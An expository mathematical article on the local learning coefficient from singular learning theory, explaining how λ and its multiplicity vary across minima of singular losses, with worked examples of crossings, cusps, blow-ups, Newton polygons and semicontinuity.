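# How the local learning coefficient varies across the minima of a singular loss

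## What is the local learning coefficient of a single point?

The local learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters around one minimum of a loss function shrinks as the allowed excess loss approaches zero. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose best parameters are not unique, such as neural networks. Watanabe's 2001 coefficient describes a whole model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025) defined the version for a single point in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The choice of point matters because two settings of a network's parameters can compute the same function and still have different coefficients.

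### Excess loss and the zero-loss set

A model's d parameters form a vector w. The population loss L(w) is the average loss over the whole data distribution, and the excess loss K(w) is L(w) minus the lowest value that L takes. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a model that predicts a vector of numbers with Gaussian noise of variance σ², K is the squared distance between the predicted and true vectors, divided by 2σ². K is never negative, and the values of w with K(w) = 0 make up the zero-loss set.

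In classical statistics this set is a single point. According to *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026), a model is regular only if exactly one parameter minimises K, that parameter is not on the edge of the parameter space, and the Fisher information matrix is invertible there, so K curves upward in every direction. A model that fails any of these conditions is singular.

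Even tiny neural networks fail the first condition. A network with one input, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity has output b·a·x. If the true function is x, then K is (ab − 1)² up to a constant factor, and every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum. Doubling a and halving b changes the parameters but not the function. Each hidden unit with a ReLU activation can be rescaled in the same way by any positive factor, so a large network has high-dimensional continuous sets of minima. The codimension of the zero-loss set near a point is d minus the set's dimension there, so it is 2 − 1 = 1 for the curve ab = 1 and d for an isolated minimum.

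The theory assumes that K is real-analytic near the minimum, meaning that a convergent power series represents it there. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh normally satisfy this, but the kink in a ReLU can break it.

### The volume law

Choose a point w of the zero-loss set and a small ball B around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the part of B where K is below ε. As ε goes to zero,

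V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ a positive rational number and m a positive whole number. The exponent λ(w) is the local learning coefficient of w, and m(w) is its multiplicity.

With a single parameter and K = w², the condition K < ε means |w| < √ε. The stretch of nearly optimal parameters has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With K = w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. The minimum with the lower λ has the longer stretch around it, by a factor of 100 at ε = 10⁻⁸, and the ratio grows as ε falls.

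The logarithm can appear only when there are at least two parameters. For example, take K = x²y² on the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1 (a square works as well as a ball). Then K < ε when |xy| < √ε, and integrating over x gives an area of 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε). The second term dominates as ε → 0, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. When λ is equal, a higher m means more volume. One point is therefore more degenerate than another if its λ is lower, or if its λ is the same and its m is higher.

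Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as an amount of information. Halving a small tolerance ε divides the volume of the nearly optimal region by about 2^λ, so specifying that region takes about λ more bits.

For a regular minimum, the law gives the familiar parameter count. Near such a minimum w, K lies between two multiples of the squared distance to w, so the region K < ε is about √ε wide in each of d directions and its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Hence λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the curvature affects only the constant c. Directions along which K stays at zero add nothing to λ. If K is a sum of r squared coordinates, its zeros form a linear subspace of codimension r, and λ = r/2. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) also uses this example. This is why Suzuki and colleagues describe λ as half an effective number of parameters, and Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics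 along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, describes it as half a local codimension. Neither description is a definition, since the minimum of w⁴ has codimension 1 but coefficient 1/4.

### Why the pair belongs to the point

The exponent can depend on the size of the ball. Let K = x²(x − 1)⁴, which has minima at 0 and 1. A ball of radius 1/2 around 0 gives the exponent 1/2. A ball of radius 2 around 0 also contains the minimum at 1, where the nearly optimal stretch has length about 2ε^(1/4). As ε shrinks, this stretch becomes much longer than the one around 0, so the exponent drops to 1/4 even though K is the same near 0.

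Lau and colleagues require only that the ball contain no parameter with a lower loss than its centre, and the ball of radius 2 meets that condition. In an appendix, where they connect λ to the free energy (minus the logarithm of the unnormalised posterior mass near w), they add that no other minimiser in the ball may have a lower λ. The definition in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) is better worded because it includes the safeguard, by requiring a sufficiently small neighbourhood. Larsson states the law with the same λ and m for every sufficiently small ball, so the pair (λ, m) is a property of the point, and shrinking the ball further can change only c.

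The point has to be in the interior of the parameter space, because at the boundary the exponent depends on the boundary's shape. For example, Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, computes the exponent of xy² at the origin over two wedges of the positive quadrant, and finds 2/3 where x ≤ y and 1/2 where y ≤ x. At an interior point, weighting the volume by any smooth positive prior density doesn't change λ or m.

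### The first pole

Areas are awkward to compute for complicated K. Most calculations use an integral instead:

ζ(s) = ∫ K(w)^(−s) dw, taken over B.

For positive s, the integrand becomes infinite on the zero-loss set, and it grows faster near that set when s is larger. The integral is finite for small positive s. The first value at which it diverges is λ, and the order of the pole there is m. With K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, ζ(s) = 2/(1 − 2s), which has a simple pole at s = 1/2. With K = x²y² on the square, the integral splits into two such factors, so ζ(s) = 4/(1 − 2s)², which has a double pole at s = 1/2.

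The two definitions agree because grouping the points of B by their value t of K turns ζ(s) into ∫ t^(−s) dV(t). If the volume V(t) grows like t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1), this integral diverges like 1/(λ − s)^m. ζ is thus a Mellin transform of the volume's rate of growth, and Lin inverts the transform to recover the volume from the poles.

Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold of K at w. Conventions differ between papers, so it is easy to be off by a factor of two when comparing them. Lin often works with a set of functions whose squares sum to K, and the threshold of such a set is 2λ. Lau and colleagues integrate K to a positive power, which puts the pole at −λ.

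### Rules of calculation

We start with monomials because the general case reduces to them. Suppose K = x₁^(2k₁) ··· x_d^(2k_d) and the volume element carries a weight |x₁|^(h₁) ··· |x_d|^(h_d), as it will after a change of variables. The integral then splits into one-dimensional integrals, and each coordinate j with k_j > 0 contributes a pole at (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). At the origin, λ is the smallest of these numbers, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For K = x²y⁴ without a weight, the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

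Lau and colleagues use x²y⁴ to illustrate a degenerate basin, and very small real networks can produce a loss of this form. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) considers one hidden unit whose activation raises its input to the power r, so that the output is b(ax)^r. If the true function is zero, K is a multiple of a^(2r)b², and λ at the origin is 1/(2r). Setting r = 2 gives the same form as x²y⁴. If the true function is any nonzero member of the family, the coefficient is 1/2, so λ depends on the true function as well as the architecture.

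When K is a sum of two functions of separate variables, its coefficient is λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and its multiplicity is m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. For x² + y⁴ this gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and m = 1. Lin proves this using the integral of e^(−NK), which behaves like N^(−λ)(log N)^(m−1) for large N. The integral for the sum is the product of the integrals for the two functions, so the powers of N add, and so do the powers of log N.

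A product of two functions of separate variables has the smaller of their two coefficients, with the multiplicity that belongs to it. If the coefficients are equal, the multiplicities add, because the two ζ integrals multiply and the orders of their poles add where the poles coincide. For example, x² and y² each have λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so x²y² has λ = 1/2 and m = 1 + 1 = 2, which matches the area calculation.

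We can also replace K with any simpler function that stays within constant factors of it near w, since this changes the volume by at most constant factors. For example, e^(xy) − 1 − xy is comparable to x²y² near the origin, so it has the pair (1/2, 2). Such replacements are very useful in statistics, where K contains many logarithms. Lin shows that for a model with finitely many outcomes, all of positive probability under the truth, K is comparable to the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This sum is a polynomial whenever the model's probabilities are polynomials. A one-sided comparison still gives a bound, because if K is at least a positive constant multiple of another nonnegative function, its λ is at least as high as that function's.

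Finally, λ and m do not change under any analytic change of coordinates that has an analytic inverse. The Jacobian determinant of such a change lies between two positive constants near w, so, as Lau and colleagues argue, the old and new volumes differ by bounded factors. For the network b·a·x near a point with ab = 1, we can take a and u = ab − 1 as the new coordinates. Then K is a multiple of u², so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 all along the curve ab = 1. However, the curvature of (ab − 1)² across the curve is about fifty times as large at a = 10 as at a = 1. Rescalings of this kind have been a problem for flatness measures that rely on curvature, but they do not change λ.

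Item response theory, which models answers to test questions, gives a small example that uses both the sum and product rules. The log-odds that a respondent of ability θ gets a question right are a(θ − b), where b is the question's difficulty and a is how well it discriminates between respondents. Suzuki and colleagues set the first respondent's ability to zero and look at the origin when every true probability is 1/2. With one question and one respondent, K is comparable to a²b², so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A second respondent of unknown ability θ adds a²(b − θ)², which makes K comparable to a²(b² + (b − θ)²). The factor b² + (b − θ)² is comparable to b² + θ², which has λ = 1 by the sum rule. The product rule then gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1 for K, so the second respondent lowers the multiplicity but doesn't change the coefficient.

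### Blow-ups

These rules fail when terms share variables in a complicated way. We can then use a blow-up, a change of variables that replaces a point with the set of directions through it. The easiest example is K = x² + y², where we already know that λ = 1 and m = 1 because the region K < ε is a disc of area πε.

Divide the plane into the part where |y| ≤ |x| and the part where |x| ≤ |y|. In the first part put y = xt, so that t is the slope of the line from the origin and runs from −1 to 1. Then

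K = x² + x²t² = x²(1 + t²), and dx dy = |x| dx dt.

The factor 1 + t² lies between 1 and 2, so we can drop it. This leaves the monomial x² with the weight |x|, so k = 1 and h = 1, and the monomial rule gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The other part of the plane gives the same result with x and y exchanged, which confirms λ = 1 and m = 1. All points with x = 0 in the new coordinates correspond to the origin in the old ones, so the map has no inverse there and the invariance rule does not apply. The calculation therefore has to include the weight |x|, and omitting it would incorrectly give λ = 1/2.

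Blow-ups are useful in the test model with two questions and two respondents. At the origin K is comparable to a₁²b₁² + a₂²b₂² + θ²(a₁² + a₂²), and no grouping of the terms separates the variables. Blowing up the origin of the (a₁, a₂) plane with a₂ = a₁t gives the weight |a₁| and turns K into a₁² times a function comparable to b₁² + θ² + t²b₂², which does not involve a₁. The factor a₁² with its weight has coefficient 1, and the other factor has 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2. The smaller coefficient determines the result, so λ = 1 and m = 1. The part of the plane where |a₁| ≤ |a₂| gives the same values by symmetry.

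One blow-up is often not enough to turn K into a monomial, but Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable changes of variables, together called a resolution of singularities, turn any analytic K into monomials with monomial weights. Several regions of the resolved space may lie over the same point w, so λ(w) is the smallest (h + 1)/(2k) anywhere above w, and m(w) is the largest number of coordinates that attain it together at one place above w. By this theorem, λ is always rational.

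Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but finding one explicitly is hard. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present what they believe is the first deterministic algorithm that computes λ exactly for every polynomial in two variables. For larger models, researchers derive exact values one model family at a time, and estimate λ by sampling where no such analysis exists.

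### The coefficient of a whole model

Each point of the zero-loss set has its own λ. If the parameter space is closed and bounded, the model's learning coefficient is the lowest of these values, and its multiplicity is the highest m among the points with that λ. For K = x²(x − 1)⁴ on an interval with both minima inside it, the model's learning coefficient is 1/4, the value at x = 1.

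## Does the coefficient change where two lines of minima cross?

Where two lines of minima cross, λ can stay the same while the multiplicity m rises. The smallest example is the one-unit linear network with output w₂·w₁·x. When the true function is x, the minima form a smooth curve, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every point. When the true function is zero, the excess loss is a multiple of K = (w₁w₂)², so the minima are the two axes, which cross at the origin.

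### The product loss

Near an axis point such as (1, 0), w₁ stays close to 1, so K is comparable to w₂², which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The same argument works at every axis point except the origin, where neither weight is bounded away from zero. There, λ is still 1/2 but m = 2, as already found for x²y².

In the strip where w₁ runs from 1/2 to 3/2, K ≤ ε means |w₂| ≤ √ε/w₁, and integrating over w₁ gives an area of 2√ε·log 3. The earlier calculation gave an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) for the square [−1, 1]². Both areas contain the factor √ε, but only the area for the square, which includes the origin, also contains log(1/ε).

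We can see where the logarithm comes from by cutting the right half of the square into bands: w₁ from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on towards the origin. Each band is half as wide as the one before it, but the nearly optimal region inside it is twice as tall, so every band contributes the same area, 2√ε·log 2. This continues until w₁ = √ε, where the region fills the whole height of the square. The number of bands is therefore about log₂(1/√ε), which grows as ε falls. A small ball around (1, 0) meets at most two bands however small ε is, so the area of the region inside the ball has no logarithm.

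The size of the square hardly matters. For the square [−r, r]², the area is 4√ε(1 + 2 log r + ½ log(1/ε)). The leading term, 2√ε·log(1/ε), does not depend on r, so the logarithm comes from the origin rather than from the length of axis inside the square.

In numerical work, this logarithm is easy to mistake for a lower λ. As ε goes from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the area in the strip falls by a factor of 100, consistent with an exponent of 1/2. The area in the square falls from 0.224 to 0.00408, a factor of only about 55. Fitting a pure power law to those two areas gives an exponent of about 0.435, which would wrongly imply that λ drops at the crossing. Reducing ε shrinks this error very slowly, because the slope of log-area against log ε is 1/2 − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)), which reaches 0.49 only when ε is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

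The same result holds when the lines of minima are curved. If two smooth curves cross at a nonzero angle, an analytic change of coordinates turns them into the axes. As long as K is then x²y² times a positive function, the crossing has learning coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 2. It is more degenerate than neighbouring minima only by a logarithmic factor, which is why Bayesian posterior mass concentrates slowly near the origin.

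### Longer products

A chain of L linear layers with one unit each has the loss K = (w₁·…·w_L)² when the true function is zero. Near a minimum where exactly k of the weights are zero, the other weights only rescale K, so K is comparable to a product of k squares, and the monomial rule gives λ = 1/2 and multiplicity m = k. With three layers, the minima form the three coordinate planes. A typical point of a plane has m = 1, a point where exactly two planes cross has m = 2, and the origin has m = 3.

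A higher m can mean a lot of volume at realistic tolerances. In the cube [−1, 1]^k, the nearly optimal region takes up the fraction

√ε · (1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2! + … + ℓ^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where ℓ = log(1/√ε).

At ε = 10⁻⁸ this is 0.01% for one zero weight, 0.10% for two and 0.53% for three. The origin of the three-layer chain thus has about 53 times the relative volume of a typical minimum, with the same λ. (For products of matrices, λ itself can vary, as it does in reduced-rank regression.)

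### Crossings that lower λ

The loss K = w₁²w₂⁴ has the same zero-loss set as (w₁w₂)², namely the two axes, but different coefficients. On the axis w₁ = 0, away from the origin, K is comparable to w₁² and λ = 1/2. On the axis w₂ = 0, away from the origin, K is comparable to w₂⁴ and λ = 1/4. At the origin, λ = 1/4 and m = 1 by the earlier monomial rule, so λ has the same value there as on the more degenerate axis. The area in the square is 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε, with no logarithm. Along the axis w₁ = 0, λ therefore drops from 1/2 to 1/4 at the crossing, while along the axis w₂ = 0 it doesn't change.

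The unit with a squared activation from Graziani computes the zero function, which is the true function here, when either its incoming or its outgoing weight is zero. The coefficient λ is 1/2 where only the outgoing weight is zero and 1/4 where only the incoming weight is zero.

A crossing can also produce a value lower than that of any line through it. Two lines are enough if K has an extra factor that vanishes only where they cross: x²y²(x² + y²) has λ = 1/2 along both axes but 1/3 at the origin. If K is just a product of powers of the lines' equations, it takes at least three lines. Let K = (xy(x + y))², whose minima are the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 0. On each line, away from the origin, λ = 1/2 and m = 1. No change of coordinates turns three lines through a point into axes of the plane, so the origin needs a blow-up. Put y = xt, where t is the slope. Then

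K = x² · (xt)² · (x + xt)² = x⁶ t² (1 + t)², and dx dy = |x| dx dt.

Let t run from −2 to 2, so that the line x + y = 0, which has slope −1, lies well inside the range. The origin of the old plane has become the whole line x = 0 in the new one, and λ is the lowest value found anywhere on it:

- Where t is neither 0 nor −1, K is comparable to x⁶ with the weight |x|, which gives (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.
- At t = 0, K is comparable to x⁶t², and the candidates are 1/3 from x and 1/2 from t.
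- At t = −1, the coordinate u = 1 + t turns K into a multiple of x⁶u², with the same two candidates.

In the remaining steep directions, substituting x = ys with s from −1 to 1 gives y⁶s²(1 + s)² with the weight |y|, which leads to the same numbers as before. The two parts of the plane overlap, but counting some area twice changes only the constant. The lowest value is 1/3, and only one coordinate attains it at each place, so λ = 1/3 and m = 1 at the origin.

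The same blow-up explains why two lines are a special case for losses of this form. For n distinct lines through a point, with K the square of the product of their equations, the blow-up gives x^(2n) with weight |x|, which contributes the candidate 2/(2n) = 1/n. Each line contributes 1/2. With two lines the candidates tie, so λ stays at 1/2 and m rises to 2. With three or more lines, 1/n is smaller, so λ = 1/n. With three lines, the nearly optimal area in each band doubles each time the distance to the origin halves, whereas with two lines it stays the same.

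Adding x⁸ + y⁸ to the three-line loss makes the origin the only minimum, but λ there is still 1/3. This is because most of the nearly optimal area lies within about ε^(1/6) of the origin, where the added terms are only of order ε^(4/3). Paemurru (2024), in *Reading the log canonical threshold of a plane curve singularity*, gives a similar example over the complex numbers, where adding x⁹ + y⁷ to the same polynomial leaves its threshold at 1/3.

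### Lower values without a crossing

The minima of K = (y² − x³)² form a single curve with a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. Everywhere else on the curve, y² − x³ can serve as a coordinate, so λ = 1/2. At the cusp, substitute x = ε^(1/6)X and y = ε^(1/4)Y. Then y² − x³ = √ε(Y² − X³), and K ≤ ε becomes (Y² − X³)² ≤ 1, which no longer contains ε. This fixed region has two infinitely long arms, but their width shrinks like X^(−3/2), so its area is finite. The original area is therefore proportional to ε^(1/6 + 1/4) = ε^(5/12), which gives λ = 5/12 and m = 1. (For two crossing lines the same trick fails, because the arms shrink only like 1/X and the fixed region has infinite area.)

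Paemurru gives a formula that covers both the cusp and the three lines. For f = x^a y^b (x^p + y^q), the complex threshold is the smallest of 1, 1/a, 1/b and

(1/p + 1/q) / (1 + a/p + b/q),

leaving out 1/a or 1/b if that exponent is zero. It gives 2/3 for xy(x + y) and 5/6 for the cusp. Squaring a function halves its threshold, so these are the values 1/3 and 5/12 again. Complex and real thresholds can differ in general, but they agree here. The formula also settles what happens when two smooth curves touch instead of crossing at an angle. For y(y − x²) it gives 3/4, hence λ = 3/8 for the squared loss. Tangency lowers λ where an ordinary crossing does not.

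A low λ can also occur on a separate component. In *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) use the loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, whose minima are the line w₁ = 1 and the isolated point at the origin. The line has λ = 1/2. The origin has λ = 1/4 because K grows like the eighth power of the distance around it, even though the point has higher codimension than the line. So a crossing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lower λ. The coefficient depends on how slowly K grows around the point, which a drawing of the zero-loss set does not show.

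A crossing in the set of functions that a network can compute need not be a crossing in its parameter space. Graziani studies networks whose activations are powers, and looks at functions where several sheets of the set of computable functions meet. In one case, three separate families of parameters produce the same function, each family consisting of a parameter and its images under the network's symmetries. The model has eight dimensions once the symmetries are discounted, and λ = 4 and m = 1, as at a typical function. A small ball around any of these parameters contains members of only one family, so the crossing affects neither λ nor m.

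### An exact algorithm for two parameters

For polynomial losses in two variables, the Newton polygon often gives λ. Each monomial x^α y^β with a nonzero coefficient in K contributes a point (α, β) and the quadrant above and to the right of it. The polygon is the convex hull of these quadrants. The diagonal from (0, 0) enters the polygon at some point (δ, δ), and in suitable coordinates λ = 1/δ.

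| Loss K | Exponents of its monomials | δ | λ at the origin | λ at other minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (xy)² | (2,2) | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x²y⁴ | (2,4) | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 on x = 0, 1/4 on y = 0 |
| (xy(x + y))² | (4,2), (3,3), (2,4) | 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (y² − x³)² | (0,4), (3,2), (6,0) | 12/5 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| (y(y − x²))² | (0,4), (2,3), (4,2) | 8/3 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

Lin proved that λ is at most 1/δ, so a polygon drawn in unsuitable coordinates can only overestimate λ. For example, the polygon of K = (y − x²)⁴ has δ = 8/3, which would give λ = 3/8, but K is the fourth power of a coordinate, so the true value is 1/4. Together, the terms on the edge that the diagonal meets contain the factor y − x² four times. This is more than δ, which shows that the coordinates are unsuitable. Replacing y by y + x² turns K into y⁴, and the new polygon has δ = 4, which gives the correct value.

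Alexander Varchenko introduced this method in 1976 for isolated singular points, and later authors extended it. Collins (2017), in *Log-canonical thresholds in real and complex dimension 2*, describes how to build the change of coordinates one term at a time. Find a factor y − bx^p that occurs more than δ times on the edge, shift y by bx^p, draw the new polygon, and repeat until no factor occurs too often. (Sometimes x and y have to swap roles.)

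However, the shifts may never end. For example, the minima of K = ((1 + x)y − x)² lie on the smooth curve y = x/(1 + x), so λ = 1/2. The power series of that curve, x − x² + x³ − …, has infinitely many terms, and each shift removes only one. The successive polygons give estimates of 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on, which approach 1/2 without reaching it. Paemurru's procedure has this limitation too. It gives an exact fraction for isolated singularities, but when the singular points form a curve, as they always do for a loss with a curve of minima, it may give only closer and closer approximations. Paemurru also notes that no algorithm can do better for arbitrary power series, since none can decide whether such a series is zero.

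For polynomials, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found when it is safe to stop shifting. If K has degree d_x in x and d_y in y, two different solution curves y = φ(x) of K = 0 can agree only up to the power (d_y + ½)d_x of x, a limit that comes from the discriminant of K. Once the shifts reach this power, a factor that still occurs too often must come from a single curve that K contains to some power q, rather than from several curves lying close together, and then λ = 1/q. In the example both degrees are 2, so the limit is 5. After five shifts the polygon still gives 7/12, but the algorithm returns 1/2.

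A factor that occurs more than δ times accounts for over half of the relevant roots, so there is at most one such factor. Its coefficient b is rational whenever the coefficients of K are, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The number of operations grows roughly as d_x²d_y⁴.

The algorithm computes λ at the origin, and extending it to the whole zero-loss set takes little extra work. K factors into powers of polynomials without repeated factors. At a smooth point of the zero-loss curve, if the polynomial defining the curve there appears in K to the power q, then λ = 1/q. The finitely many remaining points, such as crossings and cusps, can each be shifted to the origin and treated separately. If such a point has irrational coordinates, the shifted polynomial may no longer have rational coefficients, a case Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues leave open. The algorithm also returns only λ, not m,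 so on the product loss it would give 1/2 at every minimum, including the crossing.

They tested it on small networks that repeatedly apply one 2×2 matrix, with first row θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁² and second row θ₁², θ₂². Between layers, the activation raises each number to the power r. The true function is zero, and they computed λ at the origin. To get a polynomial, they replaced K with a comparable quantity, the sum of the squared coefficients of the network's output. With one layer, this sum is (θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴. Its first polygon suggests λ = 1, but the factor θ₁ + θ₂ occurs twice on an edge with δ = 1. After one shift, the leading terms are θ₂² + 3θ₁⁴, so λ = 3/4, which agrees with the sum rule.

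They tried one to five layers with r from 2 to 4, and twelve of the fifteen cases finished within an hour. For r = 2, the values of λ for one to five layers are 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. All twelve results fit the formula λ = 3(r − 1)/(4(r^L − 1)), where L is the number of layers. This is an observed pattern, not a theorem, but noisy estimates would hardly have revealed it. The slowest case with r = 2 took 220 seconds, most of it spent expanding the polynomial.

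The researchers also used the exact values to check stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that adds noise to minibatch gradient steps. Its estimates were too low in all twelve cases. For r = 2, the error grew from 9.7% with one layer to 75.2% with five, although the researchers used the same sampler settings for every network.

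## In which direction can the coefficient jump between neighbouring minima?

Moving along a set of minima onto a special point can lower λ or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. All the crossings and cusps above fit this rule. The proof uses little more than the fact that a small ball fits inside a larger one.

The argument starts by describing λ(w) as the value of s up to which K^(−s) has a finite integral near w. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) uses this as the definition.

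1. Choose a ball B around w so small that the integral of K^(−s) over B is finite for every s below λ(w).
2. Let w′ be another minimum inside B, and put a smaller ball B′ around w′ that lies entirely within B.
3. Since K^(−s) is never negative, its integral over B′ is at most its integral over B, so it is finite for every s below λ(w).
4. The integral near w′ therefore cannot diverge before s reaches λ(w), which means that λ(w′) ≥ λ(w).

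Mathematicians call this property lower semicontinuity. It restricts the coefficient only at minima close to w. On a separate component further away, the coefficient can be higher or lower than at w.

### The rule for the pair

Jin (2026) derives the same inequality from volumes in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, an economics paper on which of several equally good explanations a Bayesian agent comes to believe. For every ε, the nearly optimal part of B′ lies inside the nearly optimal part of B, so it cannot have more volume. This comparison also constrains the multiplicity. Either λ(w′) is greater than λ(w), or the two are equal and m(w′) is at most m(w), so no minimum close enough to w is more degenerate than w.

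No such rule holds for the multiplicity alone. It rises from 1 to 2 at the crossing of the product loss, where λ stays at 1/2, but it can also fall if λ falls too, as it does in the test model with two questions and two respondents. When every true probability is 1/2, K is comparable to a₁²b₁² + a₂²b₂² + θ²(a₁² + a₂²) near every minimum, not only at the origin. Suzuki and colleagues derive λ and m at every minimum for any number of questions and respondents, and in this case their formulas give the following values.

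| Part of the zero-loss set | Dimension | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = a₂ = 0, the rest free | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ = b₁ = θ = 0, with a₁ and b₂ nonzero (or the same with the questions swapped) | 2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| b₁ = b₂ = θ = 0, with a₁ and a₂ nonzero | 2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| b₁ = b₂ = θ = 0, with exactly one of a₁ and a₂ nonzero | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |

If only a₁ is nonzero and it shrinks to zero, the pair stays at (3/2, 2) until the origin, where it becomes (1, 1). The origin is the more degenerate point even though the multiplicity also falls, because λ takes precedence.

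The table also shows that λ can stay the same when K loses curvature. K curves upward in two directions at a typical point with a₁ = a₂ = 0, but has no quadratic part at the origin. λ is 1 at both points.

### Why there are only finitely many values

If the zero-loss set is compact (closed and bounded), the pair takes only finitely many values on it. This is because resolving the singularities of K in a small neighbourhood of a minimum needs only finitely many coordinate charts, and the monomial rule gives the pair in each chart.

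The pair at a point of a chart depends only on which coordinates are zero there, because a nonzero coordinate contributes a factor that stays between two positive constants. A chart with d coordinates therefore gives at most 2^d pairs. The pair at a minimum is the pair at some point above it in the charts, so only finitely many pairs occur in the neighbourhood. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover a compact set, so only finitely many pairs occur there too.

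Without compactness, λ can take infinitely many values. For example, an analytic K on the whole real line can vanish to order 2n at each positive integer n, which gives λ = 1/(2n) there. A polynomial K gives only finitely many values even on the whole space, because finitely many charts resolve it everywhere.

The charts also show that the set of minima with a given pair consists of images of pieces of coordinate planes, with other such images removed. A set of this kind splits into finitely many smooth connected pieces, which are the strata. Jin states the result for λ and calls the pieces narratives, since each one corresponds to a different explanation of the same data.

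Lin conjectured that the connected sets with a constant pair are themselves the strata. Any such set that touched the closure of another would then lie wholly inside that closure. K would also vanish to the same order at every point of a given set, where the order is the lowest degree in the power series of K around that point. The loss K = x²y⁴ contradicts both parts. The pair is (1/4, 1) along the whole axis y = 0. Each half of the axis x = 0 has the pair (1/2, 1), and its closure touches the axis y = 0 at the origin without containing the rest of that axis. The order is 4 at every point of the axis y = 0 except the origin, where it is 6.

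Making the origin its own stratum fixes the first problem. The second is more serious, because Lin hoped to find the lowest λ by looking for the highest order, and the point with the highest order may not have the lowest λ. For K = (x − 1)⁴(x² + y²)³, the order is 6 at the origin and 4 on the line x = 1, but λ is 1/3 at the origin and 1/4 on the line.

Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, warns that a single minimum gives only an upper bound on a model's learning coefficient, so finding the exact value requires checking all of them. Once the strata are known, checking one point from each is enough. By semicontinuity, any limit point outside a stratum is at least as degenerate as the stratum itself, so a stratum with such a point needs no separate check. In the test model, only the three-dimensional set a₁ = a₂ = 0 contains all its limit points, so one calculation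 there gives the pair (1, 1) for the whole model.

### What symmetries preserve

A symmetry of the model is an invertible change of parameters g such that K(g(w)) = K(w) for every w. Swapping two hidden units is a symmetry, and so is multiplying a linear unit's incoming weights by a nonzero number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. In a linear network, changing the basis of a hidden layer is also a symmetry, because replacing the incoming matrix A₁ by PA₁ and the outgoing matrix A₂ by A₂P⁻¹, for any invertible matrix P, leaves the product A₂A₁ unchanged.

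If g and its inverse are analytic, g is a change of coordinates that maps a neighbourhood of w to a neighbourhood of g(w). The coordinate rule then gives both points the same λ and m. The pair (λ, m) is therefore constant along the orbit of w, the set of points to which such symmetries map w, so no such symmetry connects two minima with different pairs.

Counting orbits can sometimes limit the number of values (λ, m) takes, without resolving any singularities. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, study deep linear networks and allow changes of basis in the input and output as well as the hidden layers. When the true function is zero, changing the input and output bases alters K by at most constant factors, so λ and m stay the same. They show that these changes of basis divide the parameter space into finitely many orbits. For two layers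 with 2×2 matrices whose product is zero, there are six orbits, one for each pair of ranks that add up to at most 2, so (λ, m) takes at most six values.

Orbits and semicontinuity together constrain the pair at minima that an orbit approaches but doesn't contain. On the product loss, rescaling moves the point (1, 0) to (t, 0) for any positive t, so the pair is (1/2, 1) along this whole half-axis. No rescaling reaches the origin, but the points approach it as t shrinks. By semicontinuity, the origin must be at least as degenerate as the half-axis, and its pair is (1/2, 2).

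A similar argument works for any linear network of L layers without biases whose true function is zero. Multiplying all the weights by t multiplies K by t^(2L), so a minimum w and its rescaled copy tw have the same pair for any fixed nonzero t. Letting t go to zero then shows that no minimum is more degenerate than the one with all weights zero.

The converse fails: two minima can have the same pair without any symmetry between them. Jin's model of a worker's career has an example. With q for the worker's ability, c for circumstances and d for a threshold between 0 and 1, one version has

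K = ½q²[(c − d)⁴ + (q − c)⁴].

As a function on the whole plane, K has a line of minima, q = 0, and an isolated minimum at (d, d). Near the line, the bracket stays positive, so K is comparable to q², with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Near the isolated point, q² stays positive, so K is comparable to a sum of two fourth powers, again with λ = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and m = 1. No symmetry can take a point on the line to the isolated point, because it would have to map the minima near one onto the minima near the other, and no continuous invertible map turns a piece of a line into a single point.

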